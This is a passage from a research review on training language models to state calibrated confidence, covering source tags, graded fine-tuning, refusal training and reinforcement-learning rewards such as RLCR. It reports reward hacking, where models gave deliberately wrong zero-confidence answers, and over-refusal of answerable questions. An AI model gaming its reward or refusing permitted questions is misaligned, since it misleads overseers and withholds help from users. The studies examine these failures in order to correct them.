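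In another experiment, more directly relevant to reliability, they replaced each address with a random string, so that every page from Wikipedia might begin with the same meaningless code. The average score was again 56.7%. With short descriptions of each document's topic, written by another model, it was 56.6%. The tags therefore seem to help mainly by indicating which documents belong together.

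A model can learn that a site is often wrong only if it can connect the site's pages, so grouping is necessary for learning that a source is unreliable, but it is not sufficient. Gao and colleagues offer two explanations of their result. The model may learn to give more weight to useful groups, or it may merely organise what it learns, without learning which groups are better. Their scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

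A tag can also steer the finished model. When the researchers put the address of a trivia site before commonsense questions, accuracy was 60.9%, compared with 53.6% for the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also worked. The address evidently tells the model what sort of text to produce, but it does not guarantee accuracy. Since anyone can type an address, a developer would have to control who may supply one.

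Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with a quality score, based on educational value, in front of each document. With a two-digit score, the model matched ordinary pretraining on 100 billion tokens after 60 billion, while a score with three levels made no noticeable difference. They also put five new tokens with no assigned meaning before every document and found that the model attended to these tokens differently in good and bad documents, so models can pick up some signs of quality from text alone.

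Developers have already used source tags in pretraining large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an openly released model whose pretraining documents began with tags for content type, language, domain and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model also learned to predict these tags, and after that it only read them. The stated purpose was faster learning, and the tags do not rate accuracy. Still, the example shows that a developer can tag a corpus of trillions of tokens, so the obstacle to reliability labels is deciding which label each text should get.

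### When tags hurt

Tags can leave a model worse at judging untagged text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, showed this with artificial languages, where they knew exactly what each tag meant. They built every sentence in five steps, choosing one of two sets of grammatical rules at each, which gives 32 possible grammars. A tag revealed the choice at none, one, three or all five of the steps. Half the training sentences carried the tag.

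The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a sentence without a tag and checked whether it finished the sentence grammatically. The table gives the percentage of correct sentences.

| Steps revealed by the tag in training | 5-token opening | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| One | 80.2 | 82.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| Three | 7.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
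| Five | 0.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 82.4 |

After a short opening, models trained with detailed tags failed almost completely. Probes of their activations confirmed that they could not identify the grammar, although models trained without tags could. With longer openings they caught up, and models trained with partial tags moved slightly ahead. The models trained with detailed tags had the same average next-token loss on untagged text as the other models, so a developer who watched only the loss would miss the problem.

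Reliability labels may have the same problem, because people's questions to a chatbot are usually short and carry no label. The main tests of MeCo would not have revealed it, since they used long prompts with five worked examples before each question. However, MeCo ends with a cooldown on plain text, which may repair some of the damage, whereas Higuchi and colleagues mixed tagged and untagged sentences throughout. A comparison on short, untagged questions would settle whether MeCo has this problem.

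### Learning reliability from agreement

A model can also learn which source is reliable if one source's statements fit the rest of the training text better than another's. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, showed this by fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two fictitious outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also contained an unsourced description that matched one outlet's. The researchers defined an outlet's reliability as the share of these descriptions that matched its own.

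They then asked the model about the other 20 chatbots, for which it had only the two conflicting reports. It gave TechNews's version 98% of the time when TechNews was 100% reliable, 100% of the time at 90% reliability and 92% of the time at 75%. When the outlets were equally reliable, it gave TechNews's version 60% of the time, and the difference from an even split could be chance.

A model that always gives its best guess should follow the better outlet every time, even if that outlet is right only 75% of the time. The result therefore shows which source the model followed, but not how confident it was. The test also measured only recall. When Berglund and colleagues asked models to act on the more reliable description, for instance by answering in the language specified there, early results were inconclusive.

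In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) asked whether a source's record changes how much a model later learns from it. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model in two stages.

1. The model saw questions and answers about famous people under random aliases, along with definitions saying who each alias was. Each definition began with one of two random tags. Under one tag, the definitions always agreed with the answers. If "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answer to what xyz did was "Queen". Under the other tag, they never agreed.
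2. The model saw definitions of new aliases under both tags, with no questions or answers.

A tag's reliability here is how well its definitions agree with the separate question-answer pairs. After the second stage, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The tags were random strings, so the difference must come from what the model had learned about them in the first stage. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, grew with the tag's reliability, and first became noticeable at about a billion parameters.

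This effect is a reason to introduce tags early. If a model learns in the first part of pretraining which sources are reliable, it could absorb less from the others during the rest. The evidence for this is still limited. Both studies relied mainly on fine-tuning with small artificial datasets, though Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found the effect in models trained from scratch. They report one exception that they cannot explain. When asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions under a tag it had never seen than on those under the reliable tag, so it did not consistently favor the reliable source.

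### The bias of the labeller

Someone has to decide what counts as good text, and the model inherits that judgement. Korbak and colleagues took their toxicity marks from Detoxify, a classifier trained on human ratings of online comments. Suppose a tenth of the corpus is harmless text in a dialect, and the scorer wrongly marks 30% of it as bad, but only 10% of everything else. The dialect's share of the text marked good is then

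(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 8%

A model that writes in its "good" mode would use the dialect a fifth less often than it appears in the corpus. The evaluation would not reveal this drop, and might even count it as an improvement, because Korbak and colleagues used the same scorer to mark the training text and to grade the results. They note that filtering can amplify social bias by making the training text less diverse. Marking keeps the text in training, but the same bias can return if the model writes only in "good" mode.

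When a language model labels the texts, the labels depend on that model's judgement. The educational-value scores Fan and colleagues used came from a small predictor that imitates ratings by Llama 3 70B, but a text can sound educational and still be wrong or one-sided. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate a sample of documents for safety, trained classifiers that need less compute on those ratings, and tested the classifiers against held-out GPT-4o-mini ratings, which they treated as correct. They also used the higher of two danger scores for each text, which catches more unsafe text but also flags more harmless text.

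The objection is serious, but it applies even more to developers' existing practice of filtering corpora with similar classifiers, since the model learns nothing from a deleted text. A developer who marks texts can at least record which scorer made each mark, and can give a text several marks from scorers that disagree. For evaluation, the remedy is to use judges who had no part in the labelling.

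Neutral source tags require no labeller, since the model can infer a source's reliability from its agreement with the rest of the corpus, as in the experiments with invented outlets and aliases. But if three sites copy the same error from one another, they make each other look reliable and make a careful site that contradicts them look wrong. Higher-quality reference text would help with facts, because a developer can check an encyclopaedia's dates against records, but no such record exists for social bias. A model could learn from source tags that two newspapers lean in opposite directions, but a person would still have to decide which slant, if any, the model should discount.

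## Can a finished model be taught its confidence from labelled examples?

Developers can also ask a finished model questions whose answers they know, grade its replies, and train it further to predict the grades or to state a confidence that matches them. This takes far less data than pretraining.

### From grades to targets

Suppose a model answers the same question ten times and is right seven times. The developer can then add the question to the training data with "Confidence: 70%" as the target reply. Ten samples give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 14 percentage points. The target is also the model's estimated accuracy on the question as a whole, so even the three wrong answers would be given a confidence of 70%.

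Alternatively, each graded answer can become its own training example, labelled "right" or "wrong". If the model can distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones, it can learn to assign probabilities above 70% to the right ones and below 70% to the wrong ones. Otherwise, training still leads to 70% for all ten, because cross-entropy is lowest when the probability matches the true frequency.

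A developer who wants the model to abstain can set a threshold for the share of right answers. Wherever the share falls below it, the developer replaces the answer in the training data with "I don't know".

### Confidence in arithmetic

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, say they were the first to show a model stating calibrated confidence in its own answers. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic questions, mostly addition and subtraction, each followed by GPT-3's answer and its percentage accuracy on 100 questions of the same type. These labels can be wrong for individual questions, since an easy product like 10 × 10 would get a low confidence if GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong.

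They then tested the model on two new kinds of question. One kind had several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208", and GPT-3 answered these correctly much more often than the training questions. The other was mostly multiplication and division. The table compares the trained percentages with three alternatives. The calibration gap is a version of ECE that uses groups of equal size.

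| Source of the confidence | Several right answers: Brier score | Calibration gap | Multiplication and division: Brier score | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained percentage | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
| Probability of the answer, untrained | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Trained true/false judgement | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Same confidence every time | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

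The trained percentages were clearly best on questions with several answers. On multiplication and division, they did worse than GPT-3's untrained probabilities, and their calibration gap was more than twice that of a constant guess. The constant guess did well there partly because these questions were about as hard as the training questions. The transfer was uneven even within arithmetic, though Lin and colleagues call it reasonably good.

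Lin and colleagues also found that GPT-3 became almost as well calibrated without fine-tuning when its prompt contained 50 examples. Fifty examples cover few of the question types, so they infer that pretraining had already supplied the relevant features and that the examples mainly taught GPT-3 to express them. They call this evidence tentative. A simple classifier given only the number of digits, the operation and the number format came within 0.01 of the fine-tuned model's Brier score on questions with several answers, but was 0.05 worse on multiplication and division.

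### A thousand graded answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, extended the method to general knowledge. They graded about 20,000 answers to questions from 16 existing datasets, using GPT-3.5 Turbo for the free-text ones. They worked with LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat version of each.

The researchers compared a small classifier trained on a frozen model's activations with a LoRA adapter, which can change the activations. The best version used a form of P(True) from the adapted model as its confidence. A penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions cut average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.299 to 0.108.

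Kapoor and colleagues tested models mainly on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with the answer options removed. Every fine-tuned model separated right from wrong answers far better than the best model that was only prompted for its confidence. A thousand graded answers were almost as useful for fine-tuning as 20,000.

The training also carried over to new subjects. The graded examples included almost no social science, yet the confidence estimates were about as good there as in other subjects. Adapters trained on multiple-choice questions worked on free-text ones too, but the classifier on frozen activations transferred poorly from multiple-choice to free-text questions.

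Programming was a harder test. For Mistral 7B, ECE fell from 0.702 with prompting to 0.214 with the adapter, and AUROC rose from 0.662 to 0.851. For LLaMA-2 7B, AUROC rose from 0.569 to 0.800, but ECE worsened from 0.410 to 0.464. LLaMA-2 7B solved only 3.2% of the problems, and its adapter could rank the answers but overestimated how often they were correct.

In a preliminary study, 181 people took a multiple-choice exam with help from Mistral 7B. When the model's confidence scores were well calibrated, participants relied on it more if the score was high. They largely ignored random scores. Confidence scores helped the weakest participants most and had less effect on average accuracy.

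### Does the model consult private knowledge?

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* linked this ability to self-knowledge, but Kapoor and colleagues dispute that reading. They found that Mistral 7B separated LLaMA-2 7B's right answers from its wrong ones better than LLaMA-2 7B did. In a related earlier result, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* reports that models of every size could more easily judge answers from smaller models.

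Kapoor and colleagues also kept the right/wrong labels but replaced every answer in the training data with an incorrect one, so the adapter could learn only which questions the model tends to get wrong. It still did about as well as the classifier on frozen activations, but clearly worse than an adapter trained on the real answers. Much of the learned confidence therefore reflects how hard a question looks, and some comes from assessing the answer.

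Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained two larger models to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU. Given the answers being judged, Qwen2.5-72B made more accurate predictions for both models, probably because it could answer more of the questions itself. Without the answers, the two did about equally well, with accuracies of 77.6% for Llama 3 70B and 78.2% for Qwen. This equality is weaker evidence than it seems because Llama 3 70B gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting success for it would give about the same accuracy.

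Xiao and colleagues' more useful result is that one judge can assess many models. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models. When judging Llama 3.1 8B's answers, it reached an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a judge trained only on Llama's answers.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons can hide private knowledge. The models they studied succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions. A signal that predicts one model's success therefore also predicts another's well, even if it reflects only what the first model remembers. The researchers trained probes to predict each model's success from its own activations or from another model's, then tested them on the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. Using a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual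 questions and none on mathematics.

This test probably exaggerates the advantage. A probe on another model's activations relies partly on signs of that model's success, which mislead it on the questions where the two models disagree. But these signs could mislead the probe only if they were specific to one model, so the result is still evidence of some private knowledge of facts.

Training on labelled examples mostly teaches a model a general skill at recognising hard questions and doubtful answers. Only a small part of what it learns draws on private self-knowledge, and that part concerns remembered facts. This weakens one argument for building confidence in during pretraining, because a separate judge can supply much of the same information. The grades should still be for the model's own answers, since Xiao and colleagues found that accuracy depended strongly on which model's record they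 trained on.

### Training with ambiguity directions

*Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) avoids grading, which can be expensive. Its method, DART, trains on correct answers instead of grades and uses the model's internal representation of ambiguity to guide how training changes the model.

They first collected pairs of sentences such as "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are married to each other". The first could also mean that each has a different spouse. Subtracting the average activations for clear sentences from those for ambiguous ones gives a direction in the space of activations. The researchers found one direction for each of four kinds of ambiguity, then fine-tuned a LoRA adapter with the loss

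loss = (1 − λ) × cross-entropy + λ × (movement outside the ambiguity directions)²

Here λ is the probability the model currently assigns to the correct answer, and movement is the change in its activations from the original model. Learning the answer has 80% of the weight when λ is 0.2 and 10% when λ is 0.9. At 0.9, the loss mainly discourages activation changes in directions unrelated to ambiguity, though it penalizes these changes rather than preventing them.

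On AmbigQA, a set of factual questions that often have several readings, Llama 3.3 70B had these calibration errors, measured with a smoothed form of ECE:

| Method | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 |
| Pushing activations along an ambiguity direction, no training | 0.458 |
| Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning | 0.127 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 |
| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 |

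Ordinary fine-tuning achieved more than nine-tenths of DART's improvement. The training data may explain part of this. For questions with two readings, Nikas and colleagues included the answer to each at half weight, which directly teaches a model to divide its probability. The comparison with random directions suggests that the ambiguity directions add something, but DART improved the model's answers less than ordinary fine-tuning did. F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, rose from 0.554 to 0.596 with DART and to 0.628 with ordinary fine-tuning.

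These errors concern the probability of the answer's tokens. Verbalised confidence generally improved less. Nikas and colleagues also caution that the directions may not represent ambiguity itself. Pushing a model along one of them led it to call "the current Dalai Lama" slightly ambiguous and to invent a fifteenth Dalai Lama born in 1965.

### Stale labels and too many refusals

The correct answer to a question stays the same during training, but a grade of the model's own answer can become outdated as the model changes. Kapoor and colleagues avoid this problem by using two sets of weights. The original model writes the answer and the adapted one judges it, so training the judge doesn't change the answers. When a single model both answers and states its confidence, training it on the grades can also change its answers.

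Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, measured how quickly grades change by briefly fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered well. The probability it assigned to the correct option rose on 69% of the MMLU questions where that probability had been below 50%. Labelling these questions "I don't know" in the training data would teach the model to refuse them just as it is getting better at them. The 69% overstates the damage, however, because it counts even tiny increases. On TriviaQA, where they measured accuracy over ten sampled answers, only 12% to 23% of such questions improved.

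Refusals also spread because similar questions can get opposite labels. Suppose a model is right half the time on two nearly identical questions, and a developer keeps the answer if at least five of ten samples are right and replaces it with a refusal otherwise. Each question has a 38% chance of being labelled with a refusal, so the two get opposite labels almost half the time. Noise does less harm when the target is a number, because getting four samples right instead of five only changes the label from 50% to 40%.

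Zhu and colleagues' remedy, CRaFT, leaves out questions on which the model improves during a short fine-tuning trial. It then builds the refusal examples from the questions on which the model is least certain. The table shows the percentages of right and wrong answers for Llama 3 8B; most of the rest are refusals. The researchers trained the model on TriviaQA for the TriviaQA and Natural Questions tests, and trained it separately for MMLU.

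| Training | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong | Natural Questions right | Natural Questions wrong | MMLU right | MMLU wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 33.2 | 40.3 | 59.7 | 66.8 | 33.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.0 | 38.1 | 21.0 | 48.5 | 69.5 | 30.5 |
| Refusal training | 45.4 | 13.2 | 17.2 | 25.6 | 63.9 | 21.6 |
| CRaFT | 43.5 | 10.9 | 19.0 | 27.5 | 53.3 | 9.6 |

Refusal training eliminated most of the errors on TriviaQA but also almost a third of the right answers. On Natural Questions, which the model had not trained on, it eliminated more than half of the right answers. Refusals caused only part of this loss, because ordinary fine-tuning also lost many right answers on both datasets. The training mix also made refusals more likely, because it contained four "I don't know" examples for every real answer.

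CRaFT made the model more cautious but did not recover the lost answers on TriviaQA or MMLU. On MMLU, the model lost 10.6 points of right answers to avoid 12 points of errors. Zhu and colleagues count this as progress because each wrong answer cancels about two right ones in their score. A user who considers a missing answer as bad as a wrong one would gain little.

Training a model to refuse questions beyond its knowledge can also interact with safety training. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that a model's general ability and factual accuracy fell substantially when it was taught to refuse harmful requests first and questions beyond its knowledge second. The reverse order preserved both, so a developer can avoid at least some of the damage by choosing the order.

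Stale labels would be a much bigger problem in pretraining, when a model's knowledge changes constantly. Kapoor and colleagues think training for uncertainty during pretraining or alignment may become essential, but they expect the changing labels to make it difficult. Grading ten answers to each of 10,000 questions at 100 checkpoints would take ten million grades. [IDK]-tuning avoids this by setting its targets without grading. After pretraining, reinforcement learning can keep the grades current by scoring new answers as the model changes.

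## How does reinforcement learning train calibrated confidence?

Reinforcement learning grades a model's answers throughout training, so the grades stay current as the model changes. What the model learns about confidence depends on how those grades determine the reward.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know." A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has an expected reward of 0.01, so the model learns to guess whenever it is unsure. The reward also doesn't discourage it from claiming to be certain.

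### A reward that includes confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

reward for a right answer = 1 − (1 − q)²

reward for a wrong answer = −q²

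If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The second term penalizes misstated confidence and is zero only when q equals p. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, stating 0.5 earns 0.45, and stating 1.0 earns 0.40. The first term, p², is the average reward for stating an accurate confidence, and it grows with the chance of being right. An answer with a 60% chance can earn at most 0.36 on average, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence accurately.

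Suppose the model answers one question four times, twice correctly at 90% and 60% confidence and twice incorrectly at 90% and 20%. The rewards are 0.99, 0.84, −0.81 and −0.04, which average 0.245. Training compares each reward with that average, so it discourages the wrong answer at 90% most strongly, whereas RLVR would give both wrong answers the same reward.

### Penalties that make wrong answers pay

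A proper scoring rule is not enough by itself. An answer given with an accurate confidence of 70% incurs an average Brier penalty of 0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence incurs none. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on this penalty alone, it ended up with perfect calibration but zero accuracy, because it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

The extra 1 for a right answer must outweigh this temptation. Let S(p, 1) be the penalty for stating p and being right, and S(p, 0) the penalty for stating p and being wrong. As the chance of being right increases, the average reward of a model with accurate confidence changes at the rate

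1 − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]

For the Brier penalty, this rate is 2p, which is never negative. The logarithmic penalty is −log q for a right answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, which makes the rate 1 − log((1 − p)/p). At a 10% chance of being right, the rate is about −1.2, so a slightly better answer would lower the reward.

Under the logarithmic version of the reward, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated at 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, on average. An answer that is certain to be wrong, stated at zero confidence, earns 0. So when its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, the model can expect a higher reward for deliberately giving a wrong answer at zero confidence.

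Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. With the logarithmic penalty, the model learned to give an invalid option at zero confidence nearly every time, and its accuracy fell to zero, compared with 34.4% with the Brier penalty. But the logarithmic penalty does not always produce this behaviour. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the model trained with it kept answering and was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version.

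### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), another ICLR 2026 paper, uses the logarithmic rule without a reward for correctness. It avoids deliberate errors by separating the answer from the confidence rating. The model first writes its answer, which training then treats as fixed, like the question. It then writes a confidence from 0 to 10, and training rewards or penalizes only these confidence tokens. Training therefore never reinforces a wrong answer for being easy to judge.

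The program also treats a stated confidence of 10 as 99.9% and 0 as 0.1%, because a wrong answer at full confidence would otherwise receive an infinite penalty. The penalty for a wrong answer at 10 is still so large that the model should state 10 only if its chance of being right is above about 98%. With a Brier penalty on the same scale, the threshold would be 95%.

On TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B's ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and its AUROC rose from 0.586 to 0.859, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Some of the improvement carried over to new subjects. On medical exam questions, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On commonsense questions, ECE stayed at about 0.29, but AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

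For comparison, Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested two methods by Leng and colleagues that correct the reward model's preference for confident replies. On TriviaQA, the methods left ECE at 0.33 and 0.36, about where it started. Grading against known answers evidently gives a much stronger training signal than correcting a model of human preferences.

Rewarding Doubt doesn't make the model better at answering. A developer could run RLVR first and train confidence afterwards. Damani and colleagues tried this order with a Brier penalty. On HotpotQA, it gave an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.53. Training both together did better, with 0.03 and 0.69. They suspect that a model is a poor starting point after RLVR because its outputs have become less varied.

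### What RLCR achieved

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third included one and a third included neither, so the model often had good reason for doubt. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong and its confidence.

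The researchers then tested it on HotpotQA questions that included all the necessary paragraphs, and on six unfamiliar datasets of trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. They compared it with an RLVR model, both alone and assisted by a second 7-billion-parameter network that they trained to judge the RLVR model's answers.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE | Unfamiliar AUROC |
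|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with a separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR gave up less than one point of accuracy on HotpotQA and almost eliminated the calibration error there. On unfamiliar tasks, it halved the base model's calibration error to 0.21, which is still large. An error of that size could mean, for example, that answers given with 80% confidence are right 59% of the time. On these tasks, the model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

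The written analysis improved calibration, but most of the improvement came from the reward. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its HotpotQA responses shrank from 249 tokens to 113, and ECE rose only to 0.09. When they asked the RLVR model to add such an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Results on other models were similar but not uniform. RLCR reduced ECE on unfamiliar tasks to 0.20 for OLMo 2 7B and 0.17 for Qwen3 8B. But Qwen3 8B still had an ECE of 0.23 on HotpotQA, even though it had trained on that kind of question.

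In a second set of runs, Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. The model's analyses of its uncertainty were generic, so they also tried a supervised warm-up before RLCR, fine-tuning the model on 500 of its own solutions, each with an analysis by the larger model DeepSeek-R1. The warm-up improved ECE slightly on mathematics, from 0.10 to 0.08. On unfamiliar tasks, it improved ECE from 0.25 to 0.18 but lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 43.8%.

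Most of the drop in accuracy came from a formatting error rather than forgotten knowledge. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then entered an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against arbitrary numbers brought accuracy back to 49.8%, but ECE rose to 0.21, so the model kept only part of the calibration gain.

### How much damage does RLVR do?

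Damani and colleagues' figures support a narrower claim than their conclusion that ordinary reinforcement learning (RLVR) hurts calibration. On unfamiliar tasks, RLVR raised Qwen2.5-7B's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.40 to 0.46 after training on HotpotQA and from 0.45 to 0.49 after training on mathematics. ECE barely changed for OLMo 2 7B and Qwen3 8B. On HotpotQA itself, RLVR lowered Qwen2.5-7B's ECE from 0.53 to 0.37.

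The RLVR model claims near-certainty on almost every question, so its ECE equals its error rate, which is 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on unfamiliar questions. If training raises accuracy, calibration seems to improve too, even though the stated confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, where all the models were right about 90% of the time, the RLVR model even looked well calibrated.

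These figures measure only verbalised confidence, which was already nearly useless in the base model. The spread of a base model's sampled answers is usually well calibrated, though.

In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) measured confidence with probes instead. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. RLVR increased its average ECE on five mathematics benchmarks from 0.101 to 0.130. On the hard competition problems of AIME 2025, ECE rose from 0.155 to 0.195, and the model wrote far fewer self-corrections such as "wait, let me reconsider". But ECE fell on coding, logic and science questions, dropping from 0.263 to 0.054 on science.

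RLVR therefore does measurable damage on only some tasks, especially unfamiliar or difficult ones. More consistently, it leaves a model's stated confidence uninformative.

### A threshold that the user sets

A doctor may want an answer only if it is very likely to be right, while someone looking for ideas may welcome a guess. Kalai and colleagues describe a scoring scheme with an adjustable confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%.

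Training with a single threshold teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below that threshold. Damani and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for abstaining, so that answering has the higher expected reward when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. When they asked this model for its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA was 0.31. They add that a model that learns to abstain on hard questions may never learn to solve them, because it stops attempting them.

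Behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning covers all thresholds at once. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe the construction, which they credit to Wu and colleagues. If the model states a confidence c, the reward treats it as answering at every threshold below c and abstaining at every threshold above. With a weight w(t) for each threshold, the totals are

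reward for a right answer = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt

reward for a wrong answer = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

With the weight 2(1 − t), these become 2c − c² and −c², which is the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore trains a model for every threshold, with more emphasis on low ones. If all thresholds count equally, a right answer earns c and a wrong one earns c + log(1 − c). After training, a program can compare the model's stated confidence with the user's threshold and withhold answers below it, without retraining.

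Tan and colleagues prove that, apart from fixed amounts added for right and wrong answers, this construction covers every smooth reward of this kind that doesn't encourage misstated confidence or deliberate errors. Threshold training and RLCR describe the same family of rewards.

### Which differences between rewards matter?

In July 2026, Tan and colleagues compared these rewards in practice. The table shows some of the accuracies they found for Qwen2.5 3B. HotpotQA-Modified is their version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random. DeepMath and BigMath are sets of math problems.

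| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | HotpotQA-Modified, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (RLVR) | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| RLCR with the Brier penalty doubled | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Same, with the penalty at about a fifth | 62.7% | 20.9% | 53.3% | 31.4% |
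| All thresholds weighted equally | 61.1% | 19.2% | 33.1% | 31.7% |

The weight of the penalty matters most. Doubling the Brier penalty makes a deliberate error more rewarding, on average, than trying to answer correctly whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. The model gave up on many questions as a result, sometimes answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. On HotpotQA-Modified, it lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. Reducing the logarithmic penalty almost eliminated the problem, because a deliberate error is then more rewarding only when the chance of being right is around 1% or less.

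In theory, both flawed rewards should have made the model give up on hard BigMath problems, but it lost at most five points. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when a model learns to exploit such rewards by giving up.

A reward that is safe in theory can also train badly. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy as largely similar across the safe rewards, but weighting thresholds equally lowered it by 20 points on easy DeepMath problems. One possible cause is the size of this reward's penalties. A wrong answer at 99% confidence earns about −3.6 under it, compared with −0.98 under RLCR. Since models tend to start out overconfident, the harsher reward may disrupt early training.

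RLCR may slightly reduce accuracy. Increasing the chance of a right answer from 10% to 20% raises the expected reward by 0.10 under RLVR but only 0.03 under RLCR, because p² is almost flat near zero. RLCR therefore gives less reward for improving on the questions the model finds hardest. RLCR's accuracy was below RLVR's in nine of the ten combinations of dataset and difficulty, by at most 2.1 points. Chance could explain differences this small.

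Safe rewards differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence relative to underconfidence. RLCR's penalty is 0.04 whether a model overstates or understates a chance by 20 points. Other rewards in the family penalize one error more than the other, and models trained with them generally leaned toward overconfidence or underconfidence as the theory predicts. A medical service might accept some underconfidence to avoid overconfidence. For most purposes, these experiments give little reason to depart from RLCR's simple formula.

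### Confidence during reasoning

A model may reason for thousands of tokens before it states a confidence, and by then it may have wasted most of them on a mistaken approach. Wang and colleagues therefore train confidence during the reasoning, with a method called reinforcement learning with confidence margin (RLCM). They stop the reasoning at several points and make the model answer immediately, several times at each. The share of correct answers shows how promising the reasoning was at that point. A small probe learns to predict that share from the model's activations.

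The reward is the usual score for the final answer plus a margin. The margin is the probe's average confidence at points where at least half the forced answers were right, minus its average confidence at the other points. For example, if the probe gives 0.6 and 0.8 at two points of the first kind and 0.3 and 0.5 at two of the second, the margin is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

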